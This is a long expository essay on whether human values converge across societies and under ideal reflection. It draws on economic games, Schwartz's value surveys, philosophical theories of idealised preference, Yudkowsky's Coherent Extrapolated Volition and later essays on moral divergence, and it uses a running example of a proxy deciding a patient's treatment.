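The highest average offer, 57%, came from Lamalera in Indonesia, where crews of a dozen or more hunt whales together. People in every society departed from what pure self-interest would predict, but the differences between societies were much larger than those between students in different countries. Different instructions are unlikely to explain the gaps between societies, because one researcher used the same procedure with the Machiguenga, the Mapuche of Chile and students in Los Angeles, and got average offers of 26%, 34% and 48%.

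Two features of a society predicted its average offer: how much people gained by working with others outside their immediate family, and how much they relied on markets. Together they explained 68% of the variation in average offers in the first report by Henrich and colleagues. An individual's age, sex and relative wealth did not predict their offer. However, reliance on markets was so closely correlated (0.93) with how often people dealt with strangers that a sample this small can hardly separate the two.

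Enke, in *Market exposure and human morality*, studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. Groups that used money and traded with other communities gave more prominence in their stories to trust, helping others and universalist moral values. Enke regards the evidence that markets caused this difference as tentative.

A proxy should not infer much about a person's values from the average of that person's society. Henrich and colleagues found that differences between groups accounted for only about 12% of the variation in individual offers. The other 88% was not all due to lasting differences in people's values, since each person made a single offer and some may have chosen on a whim. Still, two people from the same society could easily differ more than the averages of two societies did.

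### What an offer reveals about values

A proposer's offer depends on beliefs about the responder as well as on values. Suppose two people each offer 40 coins out of 100. One likes to share, while the other would prefer to keep everything but expects the responder to refuse a smaller offer. An observer who sees only the offers cannot tell which person likes to share.

Henrich and colleagues tried to separate these motives by estimating which offer would have earned a proposer the most, given how often responders in that society refused. Average offers were higher than that amount in every society for which they could make the estimate, and clearly higher in about half. The higher offers could reflect caution as well as generosity, because the proposers did not know how often responders would refuse. In six groups, the average offer was only slightly above what an extremely pessimistic proposer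 would have offered to be safe.

The dictator game removes the fear of refusal, because the second player has to take whatever the first one gives. The Orma of Kenya gave 31% of the stake on average, compared with 44% in the ultimatum game. The Hadza gave 20% instead of 33%, and the Tsimane of Bolivia 32% instead of 37%. So fear of refusal may explain part of the ultimatum offers, but people still gave substantial amounts without it. They may still have cared what the researcher thought of them, since they were anonymous to each other but not to the researcher.

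Players may also have understood the game differently. The Au and Gnau rejected offers of more than half about as often as low ones. In their societies, someone who accepts a large gift must repay it when the giver chooses and is the giver's subordinate until then. A Gnau man who refuses 60 coins may like money as much as any student does, but believe these coins come with obligations. Maria might refuse to be looked after for a similar reason.

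Low offers can also be interpreted in more than one way. Henrich has since argued that these games measure how people behave in brief cash dealings, not their generosity to family or loyalty to friends. A Machiguenga proposer who keeps 74 coins may intend to spend them on relatives. The games therefore show that people in different societies treat anonymous partners differently, but are weaker evidence of differences in underlying values.

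### Choosing whom to save

Large online studies of moral dilemmas come closer to measuring priorities, because they make people choose between things they care about. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues analysed about 40 million decisions that people from 233 countries and territories made on a website. Participants chose who should die when a self-driving car's brakes failed. The strongest preferences overall were for saving humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

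Countries fell into three broad clusters, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for saving the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which included many Asian countries, and the preference for saving humans over pets was weaker in the Southern one, which included much of Latin America. Two people who both want to save the young and to save more lives can therefore disagree about whether a car should hit one child or two pensioners, if they weigh those preferences differently.

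Awad and colleagues followed this in 2020 with a study of 70,000 people in 42 countries. Participants judged three versions of the trolley problem, in which one death would save five people. In the first, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills one person. In the second, someone diverts it onto a loop, where one person's body stops it. In the third, someone pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. People in every country found the first most acceptable and the third least, but the proportion who accepted each sacrifice varied considerably between countries.

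People were less willing to accept the sacrifices in countries where it is hard to leave old relationships and form new ones. The researchers suggested that refusing to sacrifice someone shows others that you can be trusted, which matters more where friends are hard to replace. If so, the answers also reflect beliefs about other people. They are hypothetical choices by volunteers with internet access, and the Moral Machine's visitors were disproportionately young, male and educated. The results are good evidence that some rankings recur across many countries, at least among people like these. None of the dilemmas required people to weigh their own independence against their own survival.

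### The narrow samples of psychology

Before the work in small-scale societies, researchers had compared students' offers in the ultimatum game in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem, Tokyo and Yogyakarta and found little difference. According to Pacific Standard's *We Aren't the World*, the Machiguenga results made Joseph Henrich wonder which other findings about human nature would not hold in more diverse populations.

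In 2010, Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that psychologists had routinely drawn conclusions about humanity from people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies. They added that such people are often unusual by global standards, and so are a particularly poor basis for generalising.

Broader samples have since confirmed some universals. Researchers found no purely selfish society among the 15, coders found approval of cooperation in all 60 ethnographic samples, and the order of the three trolley cases was the same in 42 countries. The critique is therefore a reason not to assume that a Western result holds everywhere, but it doesn't rule out that some do. The results that held in the broader samples were mostly about the direction or order of people's preferences, and the strength of those preferences varied.

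Ethnographic archives have a bias of their own, because they mostly contain outsiders' descriptions of whole societies. Alfano and colleagues point out that researchers cannot use their archive to compare old and young people, or men and women, within a society. One of their sources describes the ideal Zulu man and woman as obedient, submissive and respectful of elders, but does not record how many young Zulu women shared that ideal.

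## Surveys of what people say matters to them

Surveys, unlike ethnographic archives, ask thousands of individuals the same questions, so researchers can compare people within a country as well as across countries. Maria's proxy needs both comparisons to judge how much other people's values reveal about hers. Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose ten types of value the proxy could use as a checklist. The questionnaires record what people say matters to them, which may differ from what they value.

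### Ten values in a circle

In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) derives the ten values from three universal requirements: individuals must meet their biological needs, people must coordinate with one another, and groups must survive. Conformity, for example, reflects the need to restrain impulses that might hurt others.

| Value | What someone who holds it wants | Broader group |
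|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | To think and act independently | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation |
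| Tradition | To keep the customs of a culture or religion | Conservation |
| Conformity | To avoid upsetting people or breaking rules | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to them | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The rows list the values in their order around a circle, so universalism in the last row is next to self-direction in the first. Tradition and conformity share a slice of the circle. Neighbouring values have similar motives, and one action can often serve both. Someone who follows a family custom acts on both tradition and conformity. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Someone who is always looking for novelty will probably neglect old customs, and someone who puts personal success first may have less time for friends who need help.

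Independence belongs to self-direction, which is close to benevolence on the circle, so the theory gives no reason to expect that a person who values independence will care less about her family. Maria's job offer forced her to choose between things that people can usually pursue together.

It is also unclear which value Maria acted on when she turned the job down. Schwartz lists loyalty under benevolence, honouring parents under conformity and family security under security. If she stayed because a good daughter does what her parents expect, rather than because she wanted to look after them, what her family expects of her now might matter more.

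Schwartz later divided the circle into 19 narrower values. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, by Schwartz, Demirutku and colleagues, reports that people in 15 samples from 10 countries distinguished all 19. Self-direction, for instance, was split into freedom of thought and freedom of action. Maria's proxy could use that distinction, because a patient who depends on others to wash and dress her loses much of her freedom of action but may keep her freedom of thought.

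### How the questionnaire scores a person

In Schwartz's first survey, people rated how important abstract values such as social justice were as guiding principles in their lives. People with little schooling found this difficult, so he developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which uses short descriptions of people, such as a woman who likes to do things in her own original way. Respondents say how much each person is like them, and researchers infer their values from the answers. Schwartz simplified the wording until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item.

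The latest version has 57 portraits, three for each of the 19 values. Answers run from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"), and a person's raw score for a value is the average of the three answers. Four of the six options express some similarity, because people tend to see values as good and rarely reject one outright.

Some people give high ratings to almost everything, so researchers often subtract each person's average rating from their score for each value. Suppose Maria averages 4.6 across all the portraits and scores 5.4 for self-direction, while her brother averages 3.4 and scores 4.8. Maria's raw score is higher, but her centred score is only 0.8, compared with 1.4 for her brother, so he gives self-direction more weight relative to his other values. Schwartz uses relative scores because people act on trade-offs between values. If someone rates every value a 6, a proxy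 can't tell from those ratings which one to sacrifice.

Centring treats differences in people's average ratings as habits of answering. If Maria really does care more than her brother about nearly everything, her centred scores will not show it. Each centred score is also measured from her own average, so if she came to care less about power and nothing else changed, her centred score for independence would rise slightly.

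A single questionnaire gives only a rough picture of one person. When Israeli students completed both the older survey and the portraits, their scores correlated at 0.67 for security, 0.60 for power, 0.50 for tradition and 0.44 for conformity. At a correlation of 0.5, scores on one questionnaire account for only a quarter of the variation in scores on the other. So if two values are close in Maria's ranking, her proxy should not rely on their order.

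### Where the circle appears and where it fits badly

Researchers test for the circle by calculating how people's ratings of different values correlate, then drawing a map that puts strongly correlated values close together. The map does not depend on which values people rate highest, so two countries can have the same circle even if their priorities are opposite. For example, if everyone in a country rated tradition one point higher, tradition might overtake security in the average ranking, but the correlations and the map would stay the same.

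Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) report the largest test of the 19-value circle in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*. They analysed answers from 53,472 people in 32 language versions. When they combined the groups with equal weight, all 19 values fell in the predicted order. They then compared each group's map with the combined one.

All 49 groups closely matched the combined map on the axis that separates personal concerns from social ones, and 40 did on the axis that separates growth from self-protection. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly failed to match on the second axis, and the fit was generally better in more developed countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that development gives people more freedom to choose goals that let them grow. They also found that people in less developed countries distinguished less sharply between achievement,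 wealth and dominance, perhaps because these distinctions matter less when people are struggling to survive.

Another possibility is that the questionnaire works less well in some places. The Philippine sample gave consistent answers for only 12 of the 19 values, the fewest of any group. Earlier versions of the portraits also failed to separate a few values clearly among Black South Africans and 12-year-old Ugandan girls. But Schwartz reports that the results in those countries matched the predicted circle much better than those from the abstract survey had. If easier questions bring out the predicted pattern, at least part of the earlier misfit came from the questions.

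Even when survey answers form a good circle, this does not show that people everywhere separate every value on the list. The European Social Survey uses a short version with 21 portraits, and *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* notes that researchers could distinguish only seven values in the survey's data and had to merge some neighbouring values. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used the longer version in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* and measured all 19 values consistently among 9,590 people in China.

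The pattern appears early in life. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* reports a picture-based survey of 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 in six countries. The children's values already had the broad structure found in adults, and a similar average ranking. This doesn't show whether the pattern is innate, since a seven-year-old has had years to learn from adults.

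### A similar average ranking

The evidence for a shared ranking of values comes mainly from Schwartz and Bardi. They used three sets of samples: adults from 13 nations, chosen to be roughly representative; schoolteachers from 56 nations; and students from 54. Within each set, they correlated each nation's average ratings of the ten values with the averages for the other nations. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the representative samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students.

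Part of this agreement comes from power, which people in most countries rate far below everything else. We can estimate how much by combining the typical scores in the 49-group study into ten values. If two countries both gave power its usual low score but assigned the other nine scores in unrelated orders, their ratings would still correlate at about 0.56 on average. The actual correlations are well above that, so people in different countries agree about more than power, but a correlation of 0.9 is further from complete agreement than it seems.

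Two groups can also rank values similarly and still differ in important ways. Teachers' and students' average ratings correlated at 0.93, yet the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten values. Teachers cared more about security and tradition, and students more about pleasure and achievement.

The ranking differed most from the usual one in Africa. Black African teachers and students in every sample rated conformity highest on average and gave self-direction unusually little importance. So did students in Fiji and the Philippines. Schwartz and Bardi tentatively suggest that many of the Africans had grown up in households of more than ten people, where relatives could live together only if they obeyed clear rules, and where children had too little privacy to develop a strong sense of independence. Answers from some samples, including those from Fiji and Uganda, were less reliable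 than elsewhere. The 49-group study does little to resolve the matter, because only two of its groups, Ghana and South Africa, were African.

Schwartz and Bardi explain the usual ranking by what groups need from their members. Families and communities depend on cooperation, so adults teach children to be helpful and honest from an early age. Groups also need people to work and solve problems, which self-direction encourages without setting members against one another. Pursuing power often harms others, so groups discourage it. The explanation is plausible, but they worked it out after seeing the ranking, so the ranking can't be used to test it.

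A proxy can use the average ranking to see what is unusual about a person. American students put benevolence first, as people in most countries do, but they stood out by rating the importance of universalism 1.7 standard deviations below the international average. Self-direction ranks near the top almost everywhere, so Maria's putting independence first does not make her very unusual. If she had put tradition first, the proxy would have learned more from her questionnaire about how she differs from other people.

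### Whether the questions mean the same everywhere

All these comparisons depend on people in different countries understanding the questions the same way. For the 49-group study, native speakers translated the portraits, someone else translated them back into English, and Schwartz checked for changes in meaning. They repeated this until he was satisfied. Back-translation catches many errors, but a sentence that comes back unchanged can still sound more old-fashioned, or more admirable, in one language than in another.

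Researchers can check for some of these problems statistically. One test is whether each portrait is related to its value equally strongly in every country, so that, for example, a given increase in how much people care about tradition raises their ratings of the tradition portraits by the same amount everywhere. Schwartz and Cieciuch found this for most of the values, though achievement and power fell slightly short even after adjustments to the model.

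A stricter test is whether people who care equally about a value give it the same rating in every country. The data failed this test for all the broad groups of values. If people in one country consistently rate a value higher than people elsewhere who care about it just as much, the ratings can still show who within that country cares more about it, but a higher national average doesn't show that its people care more. Schwartz and Cieciuch therefore warn against comparing countries' average scores directly.

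They still consider it legitimate to compare rankings. This seems a little generous, because if the portraits of tradition sound more attractive in one language, tradition will also move up that country's ranking. However, Schwartz and Bardi had some evidence that wording matters little to the overall order. When they repeatedly split the items for each value into two random halves, the halves produced similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.84.

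People may also answer in different styles, or compare themselves with different neighbours. A woman in a generous town may rate herself only moderately generous, while an equally generous woman in a selfish town gives herself the highest rating. If this happened often, surveys would make countries look more alike than they are. Fischer and Schwartz (2011) considered both problems in *Whence differences in value priorities?* and concluded that neither explained the agreement they found between countries.

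### What nationality reveals about one person

Fischer and Schwartz also asked how much people's values depend on their country. They used data on about 169,000 people from the older Schwartz survey in 67 countries, the portraits in 19 European countries, and the World Values Survey in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement between countries, and rejected strong claims that culture determines values. People nearly everywhere placed high importance on values related to autonomy, close relationships and competence. Only conformity looked like a good candidate for a value with a shared meaning within each culture.

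To see what this implies for a proxy, suppose that differences between countries account for 10% of the variation in how people rate a value. This figure is illustrative, but close to the 12% that Henrich and colleagues found for offers in the ultimatum game. Two people from the same country would then be only slightly more alike than two people from different countries. If the total variance is 1, then 0.1 lies between countries and 0.9 within them. The average squared difference between two randomly chosen people is twice the variance of the group they come from, which gives 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 for two people from the same country and 2 × (0.9 + 0.1) = 2.0 for two people from different countries.

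The table repeats the calculation for other shares. The last column gives the chance that someone from a country where the value is fairly popular rates it higher than someone from a country where it is fairly unpopular (one standard deviation above and below the average country). This assumes that ratings follow a bell curve.

| Variation between countries | Squared difference, same country | Squared difference, different countries | Chance that the person from the keener country rates it higher |
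|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 63% |
| 10% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 68% |
| 20% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 76% |
| 40% | 1.2 | 2.0 | 88% |

At 10%, a proxy who guessed from nationality alone would be wrong about a third of the time even for two countries that clearly differ, and more often for most other pairs of countries.

But the raw figures may understate how much nationality matters, because some of the variation within countries is measurement error, which largely cancels out in a national average but not in one person's score. If half of the 0.9 within countries were error, the real variation would be 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55. Countries would account for 18% of that, and most of the real variation would still be among people in the same country.

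### Abstract values and concrete issues

Another research tradition puts more emphasis on how countries differ and change. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who founded the World Values Survey, argued that people in Western countries were moving from materialist priorities, such as economic security, to postmaterialist ones, such as self-expression. In the best-known version of his measure, people choose their country's most important goals from a list of four: keeping order, giving people more say in government, fighting rising prices and protecting free speech. If Western countries become more postmaterialist while others stay as they were, national averages will move apart. This appears to contradict the finding that people in nearly all countries rank values in much the same way.

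The apparent conflict arises partly because Inglehart's questions concern particular issues, and people's answers depend on current events as well as their values. Schwartz cites research in which replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changed how many people counted as materialists. When unemployment was high, more people counted as materialists if the survey asked about jobs. When inflation was high, more did if it asked about prices. Someone who chose jobs during a recession might choose differently in the boom that followed without any change in values.

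People can also give the same answer because of different values. Schwartz points out that an intolerant member of a fringe group might choose free speech out of fear of the government. In most of the samples he examined, people who wanted citizens to have more say in government tended to value self-direction and universalism. In Israel, the people who most wanted this valued security, conformity and tradition. Schwartz attributes this to conservatives hating the government's policies at the time and feeling ignored. He was trying to persuade the European Social Survey to adopt his own questionnaire, so he had a reason to find fault with Inglehart's. But he accepted that there were persuasive arguments that Inglehart had identified an important change in the West, and recommended including the four goals in the first surveys if possible.

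Researchers in the two traditions also use their data to answer different questions. National averages can move apart without nationality becoming a good predictor of an individual's values. If the share of variation between countries doubled from 10% to 20%, researchers who study social change would rightly consider it a large shift, but the average squared difference between two people from the same country would fall only from 1.8 to 1.6 times the total variance. The gap between two countries on one value could also grow while the ranking of the ten values stayed the same.

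People's concrete answers are also evidence of their values, not just noise around the abstract ones. Two societies could both put benevolence first and disagree about whether a daughter must take her ailing father into her home. The decision about Maria's treatment is similarly concrete. Benevolence, self-direction, security and conformity all bear on it, and people who rank those four in the same order could still choose differently because they have different expectations of dependence or of their families.

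## Whether people would agree after ideal reflection

Surveys record what people think now, so they can't test whether people would agree after reflection. Philosophers have tried to work out what ideal reflection would involve and whether it would lead everyone to the same verdict. Maria's proxy also has to ask whether Maria herself would always reach the same verdict, or could reach different ones depending on how her thinking went.

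### What a better-informed self would want

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing they are incompatible. The marriage would fail, so getting what she wants would not be good for her. Because of cases like this, many philosophers who think a person's good depends on her desires appeal to her idealised preferences.

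In 1979, Richard Brandt proposed calling a desire rational if it survives when the person repeatedly and vividly considers the relevant facts. For example, if Maria dreads wheelchairs because of one frightening hospital visit as a child, her dread might fade as she learned more, but her love for her family presumably would not.

Peter Railton's 1986 version recognizes that an informed person has different needs from an uninformed one. A fully informed Maria would have no use for a second medical opinion, but the actual Maria might. So Railton treats the informed Maria as an adviser and asks what she would want the actual Maria to want or pursue.

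David Lewis held in 1989 that something is a value if people would want to want it once they had imagined it as fully as they could, and he allowed that different people might end up valuing different things. Michael Smith's 1994 theory leaves less room for such differences. Smith thinks that people have a reason to do something in given circumstances only if all fully rational people would want it done in those circumstances. If fully rational people would disagree about everything, there would be no such reasons, but he was hopeful that they would agree.

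Brandt's and Railton's theories don't depend on that hope. They imply that if an informed Maria would want the treatment for herself, and her informed brother would not want it for himself, the treatment is good for her and would be bad for him. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains why philosophers find it attractive to link a person's good to their own motives. If Maria's good had nothing to do with anything that moved her, it would be hard to see why she should care about it.

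### Whether one person has a single ideal self

Full-information theories only work if a person's informed self would reach a definite answer. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this requirement makes them unworkable. To choose between two lives, the informed self must know what each is like. Descriptions leave out how experiences feel, so she might instead live through every possible life in turn, but her memories of the earlier lives would then change the later ones. In Sobel's example, part of experiencing an Amish life is not knowing the alternatives, so someone who remembered a life in New York couldn't have that experience.

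She could instead forget each life before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But she would then remember a vast number of lives at once, and her reaction might reflect the shock of this more than the merits of any life. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, adds that a person would become someone different in some of the lives she is comparing. A nun may find her life rewarding because of her faith, and nobody can feel that reward while also seeing the convent as a contented atheist would.

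The order in which people learn things may matter too. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines an altruist who discovers that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, would turn him into an egoist. Before reading it he might call its effect brainwashing, but afterwards he would say it had opened his eyes. If his good is whatever he would want after ideal reflection, he cannot settle the matter by asking which view is true, because the answer depends on whether ideal reflection includes the novel. Having him read everything might not help, since his conclusions could depend on what he read first.

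Some conflicts would remain even with perfect knowledge of the future. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, considers someone who has all the facts and knows that if she marries she will prefer to be single, and that if she stays single she will prefer to be married.

The informed self may also be too strange to speak for the actual one. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, and can't explain the appeal in terms the ordinary Carlsmith would understand. The ordinary Carlsmith would rather have puppies playing in the grass. He would come to prefer the mirrors if he went through the same process, but that doesn't obviously make his current preference for the puppies a mistake. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based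 Accounts of the Good*, the intuition behind such theories is that the ends by which we evaluate a person's life should not be completely alien to her own.

Sobel had argued similarly, in a passage Murphy (1999) quotes, that the limitations idealisation removes help shape people's capacity to value things as they do. Maria couldn't be in two places, so she had to choose between her parents and a job abroad, and making that choice may have deepened her attachment to her parents. Sobel also suggests that an ideal self might see the actual person's life as a healthy person sees life after severe brain damage, and want it to end. That wish would be a poor basis for deciding about Maria's treatment, because it would be a reaction to ordinary human limitations and not to her illness.

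### How defenders can reply

Rosati argues that a person's informed self has no authority over her actual self. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, her premise is that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Rosati also thinks full-information theories identify people too closely with their current motives. A timid man may want to become brave, although nearly all his present motives are timid. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that the man's ideal of bravery is one of his motives, so the theory can take it into account. This seems right, but the theory must still specify how much the ideal counts against everything else he wants.

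A defender could also drop the requirement of full information and ask what Maria would want after learning the facts most relevant to her treatment. This doesn't require anyone to live many different lives, and it is closer to what relatives try to do. But somebody has to choose the relevant facts, and a proxy who includes the strain on carers may get a different answer from one who includes only Maria's own prospects.

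Carlsmith considers accepting some vagueness about what his ideal self would value. His possible ideal selves might disagree about a great deal, but hardly any would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so he could still be wrong to want that. Where they disagree, he treats them as advisers whose advice he can take or refuse. Like Nozick, he thinks that people partly create their values by choosing. This position is appealing for people who can still choose, but Maria can't. If her proxy creates values by choosing for her, those values may be the proxy's own.

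### Extrapolating everyone at once

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, his proposal for what a very powerful AI system should do, Yudkowsky (2004) considers the reflections of billions of people. This might seem hopeless, since even one person's reflection can go in several directions. By "volition" he means, roughly, what someone would decide with better understanding. Suppose Fred decides to ask for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. His volition is then for box B, despite his decision.

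For harder questions, the system would need a detailed model of each person's mind, and would estimate what people would want if they:

- knew more, as Fred would if he learned where the diamond was;
- thought faster, which also covers thinking more intelligently, so that someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes would see the easier way;
- were more the people they wished they were;
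- had grown up farther together, so that the system models people influencing each other and not each person deciding alone in a padded cell.

Yudkowsky illustrates the wish to be a better person with the example of Fred, who plans to kill Steve. Fred says Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves it out of Fred's volition. Two further conditions let people's wishes govern the method itself. It should count only the desires that people would want it to count, and it should be able to rewrite or replace itself if people would want that.

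Yudkowsky proposes three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how far someone's wishes contradict each other, as when a person would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. She would readily accept a short-distance result, accept a medium-distance one only after long education and argument, and find a long-distance one, such as Galaxy Joe's mirrors, incomprehensible.

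### What happens when wishes do not converge

Yudkowsky's proposal makes agreement a condition for the system to act and describes what should happen without it. It does not assume, as people often think, that all humans would agree if they thought hard enough. Asked how the method would force people's wishes to cohere, Yudkowsky answered that it wouldn't. He wrote that one possible finding is that there is nothing humanity can be said to want.

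Agreement does not have to be unanimous either. Yudkowsky would weigh how strong and settled people's wishes are, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The system would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today can follow. Yudkowsky thinks this gives the system little reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a fairly good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. Where humanity has not yet made up its mind, the system should leave the options open. If the results are too chaotic, it should put the question aside and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess.

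He later added, in the same document, that the rules for weighing agreement might not belong in the first version of the system, because they could make its mistakes harder to correct. He would also let the programmers try a few reasonable definitions of what people want, but no more, because if they kept trying definitions they would eventually find one that produced agreement, and that agreement would be due more to the number of attempts than to what people want.

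Yudkowsky expected a good deal of agreement. He noted that hatreds tend to cancel out, since each side in a conflict wants the other to lose, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. In later essays on ethics he warned against concluding too quickly that you and another human being simply have different moralities. But he also took seriously the possibility that 80% of humanity would agree on rules that the other 20% found abhorrent, and he admitted that nothing in the method ruled this out. His main safeguard was that someone could inspect the outcome and refuse to let the system proceed.

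The worry that the programmers' choices would affect the answer is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky conceded that different reasonable starting definitions of volition might lead to different final definitions, each of which might look best by its own standard. Carlsmith raises the same problem for individuals. People cannot pick the ideal method of reflection by asking which one they would choose after ideal reflection, because a method that brainwashed them could also leave them approving of it.

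### How small differences could grow

*An even deeper atheism* (Carlsmith 2024) takes up an argument by Yudkowsky and others that if an AI with slightly wrong values became powerful enough to reshape the universe, the result would be worthless to humans. Carlsmith asks why the same argument would not apply between humans. Some of his friends would happily spend eternity in a machine that gave them perfect experiences, which Yudkowsky regards as a disaster. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree on most everyday questions with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer an empty one.

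A simple calculation shows what must be true for this argument to hold. Suppose Ann and Ben rate the same options, each person's ratings follow a bell curve, and the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.9. Ann then picks her favourite. The table gives average ratings, measured in standard deviations above an ordinary option.

| Number of options | Ben's rating of his own favourite | Ben's rating of Ann's favourite | Ben's loss |
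|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.38 | 0.49 |

As Ann chooses from more options, Ben loses more in absolute terms, but he always gets 90% of what his own favourite would have given him. A wider search alone therefore doesn't make it disastrous for someone with slightly different values to choose on his behalf. It becomes disastrous only if Ann's and Ben's ratings diverge among the extreme options, and Carlsmith accepts that anyone who relies on the argument needs to say much more about when and why this happens.

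Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, describes one way that people's present agreement could weaken. People with very different outlooks all favour health, wealth and autonomy, partly because these are useful for almost any goal. For example, someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying preferences both want people to be healthy. As a society gets better at providing these useful things, it can turn to what people want for its own sake, which they disagree about.

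Suppose making everyone healthy takes 10 units of resources. Ann and Ben both want to do that first, but Ann would use anything left over for bliss and Ben would use it for wisdom. If their society has only 10 units, they agree on how to use all of them, but if it has 1,000, they agree on only 1%, even though neither has changed their mind. Someone who saw only the poorer society would have no sign that they would disagree in a richer one.

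Moorhouse and MacAskill give other reasons to discount present agreement. People who express unusual moral views risk disapproval, and groups that do so risk coercion. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the American government, after its president announced a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more, just as two walkers who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after 10 metres but may be far apart after 100 miles.

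The comparison with walkers assumes that reflection has no common endpoint. If there are moral truths that careful thinkers tend to find, people who start with different values could still end up agreeing. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that such truths would probably strike most people as weird, and that people might not act on them or might avoid learning them. If there are no such truths, they see little reason to expect people's views to converge. Even two utilitarians who agreed to maximise happiness might disagree about which experiences are happiest, or about what kind of brain produces them best.

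However, they set a very high bar by asking whether people would agree closely enough to create a future nearly as good as possible, and they think that missing a few details could lose most of its value. People could fall far short of that and still agree on how to treat the sick. Carlsmith is also more moderate than his examples suggest. He thinks many people would do far better with the universe than a machine designed only to make paperclips, and that much of the danger comes from assuming that anyone has that much power. People with different values mostly live together without any of them having such power.

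### Reasons to expect some agreement

Carlsmith accepts that humans have similar bodies, genes and ways of learning. These similarities make it likely that almost anyone would start reflecting from a concern for pain, attachment and other people's opinions. But he points out that nobody has shown the similarities are enough to make people agree after ideal reflection.

A better reason to expect agreement is that some moral disagreements rest on factual mistakes. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different effects on society. Yudkowsky likewise expected better knowledge and clearer thinking to increase agreement. How much agreement would increase depends on how many disagreements rest on facts, and people don't always know which of theirs do. Someone may say they oppose legal euthanasia because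 it would put pressure on old people, and still oppose it after being persuaded that it wouldn't.

Past moral change also suggests that further reflection might bring people closer together, provided that better arguments caused the change. Over the last few centuries many societies have abolished slavery, extended civil rights and given women more equal treatment, and the World Values Survey finds that people place more importance on self-expression as their countries grow richer. But Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest other causes, including which countries happened to industrialise first or win wars, the economic advantages of liberal attitudes, and pressure to conform for the sake of trade. They also note that people who judge past values by modern ones will see progress whatever the cause. Argument may still have mattered, since campaigners against slavery did persuade people, but we can't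 tell from the historical record how much.

People may not need to agree if they can make deals. Moorhouse and MacAskill think deals are more likely than agreement to lead to a very good future. If one group wanted to fill our galaxy with happy, fairly conventional communities and another wanted to use all the other galaxies to create as much well-being as possible, both could get nearly everything they wanted. People who care about bliss and people who care about wisdom might settle for a society that is both blissful and wise. Two groups that worship rival gods would find it harder to reach a deal, although their values look more alike. Anyone willing to bargain might also make threats, for instance to mistreat animals unless those who care about animals give in.

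It may also be a mistake to treat every remaining difference as a failure. Kirwin discusses the idea that in some parts of life, it seems fine for people to value different things. If one person prefers vanilla ice cream and another prefers peanut butter, neither is wrong. Kirwin suggests the same may be true of some more serious values. One example could be how much dependence a person would accept in exchange for more years of life.

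### What happens when people do reflect together

The closest anyone can come to an experiment on ideal reflection is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised. Researchers survey a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing material. The participants then meet for a few days to talk in small groups and question experts, after which the researchers survey them again.

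In 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to Texas for a poll called America in One Room. Among Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to live in the United States fell from about 80% to about 40%. Democrats moved too, mostly away from some of their own side's more expensive proposals. A comparison group that stayed at home changed much less. Supporters of the two parties ended up closer together on many of the issues that had divided them most, but they still disagreed.

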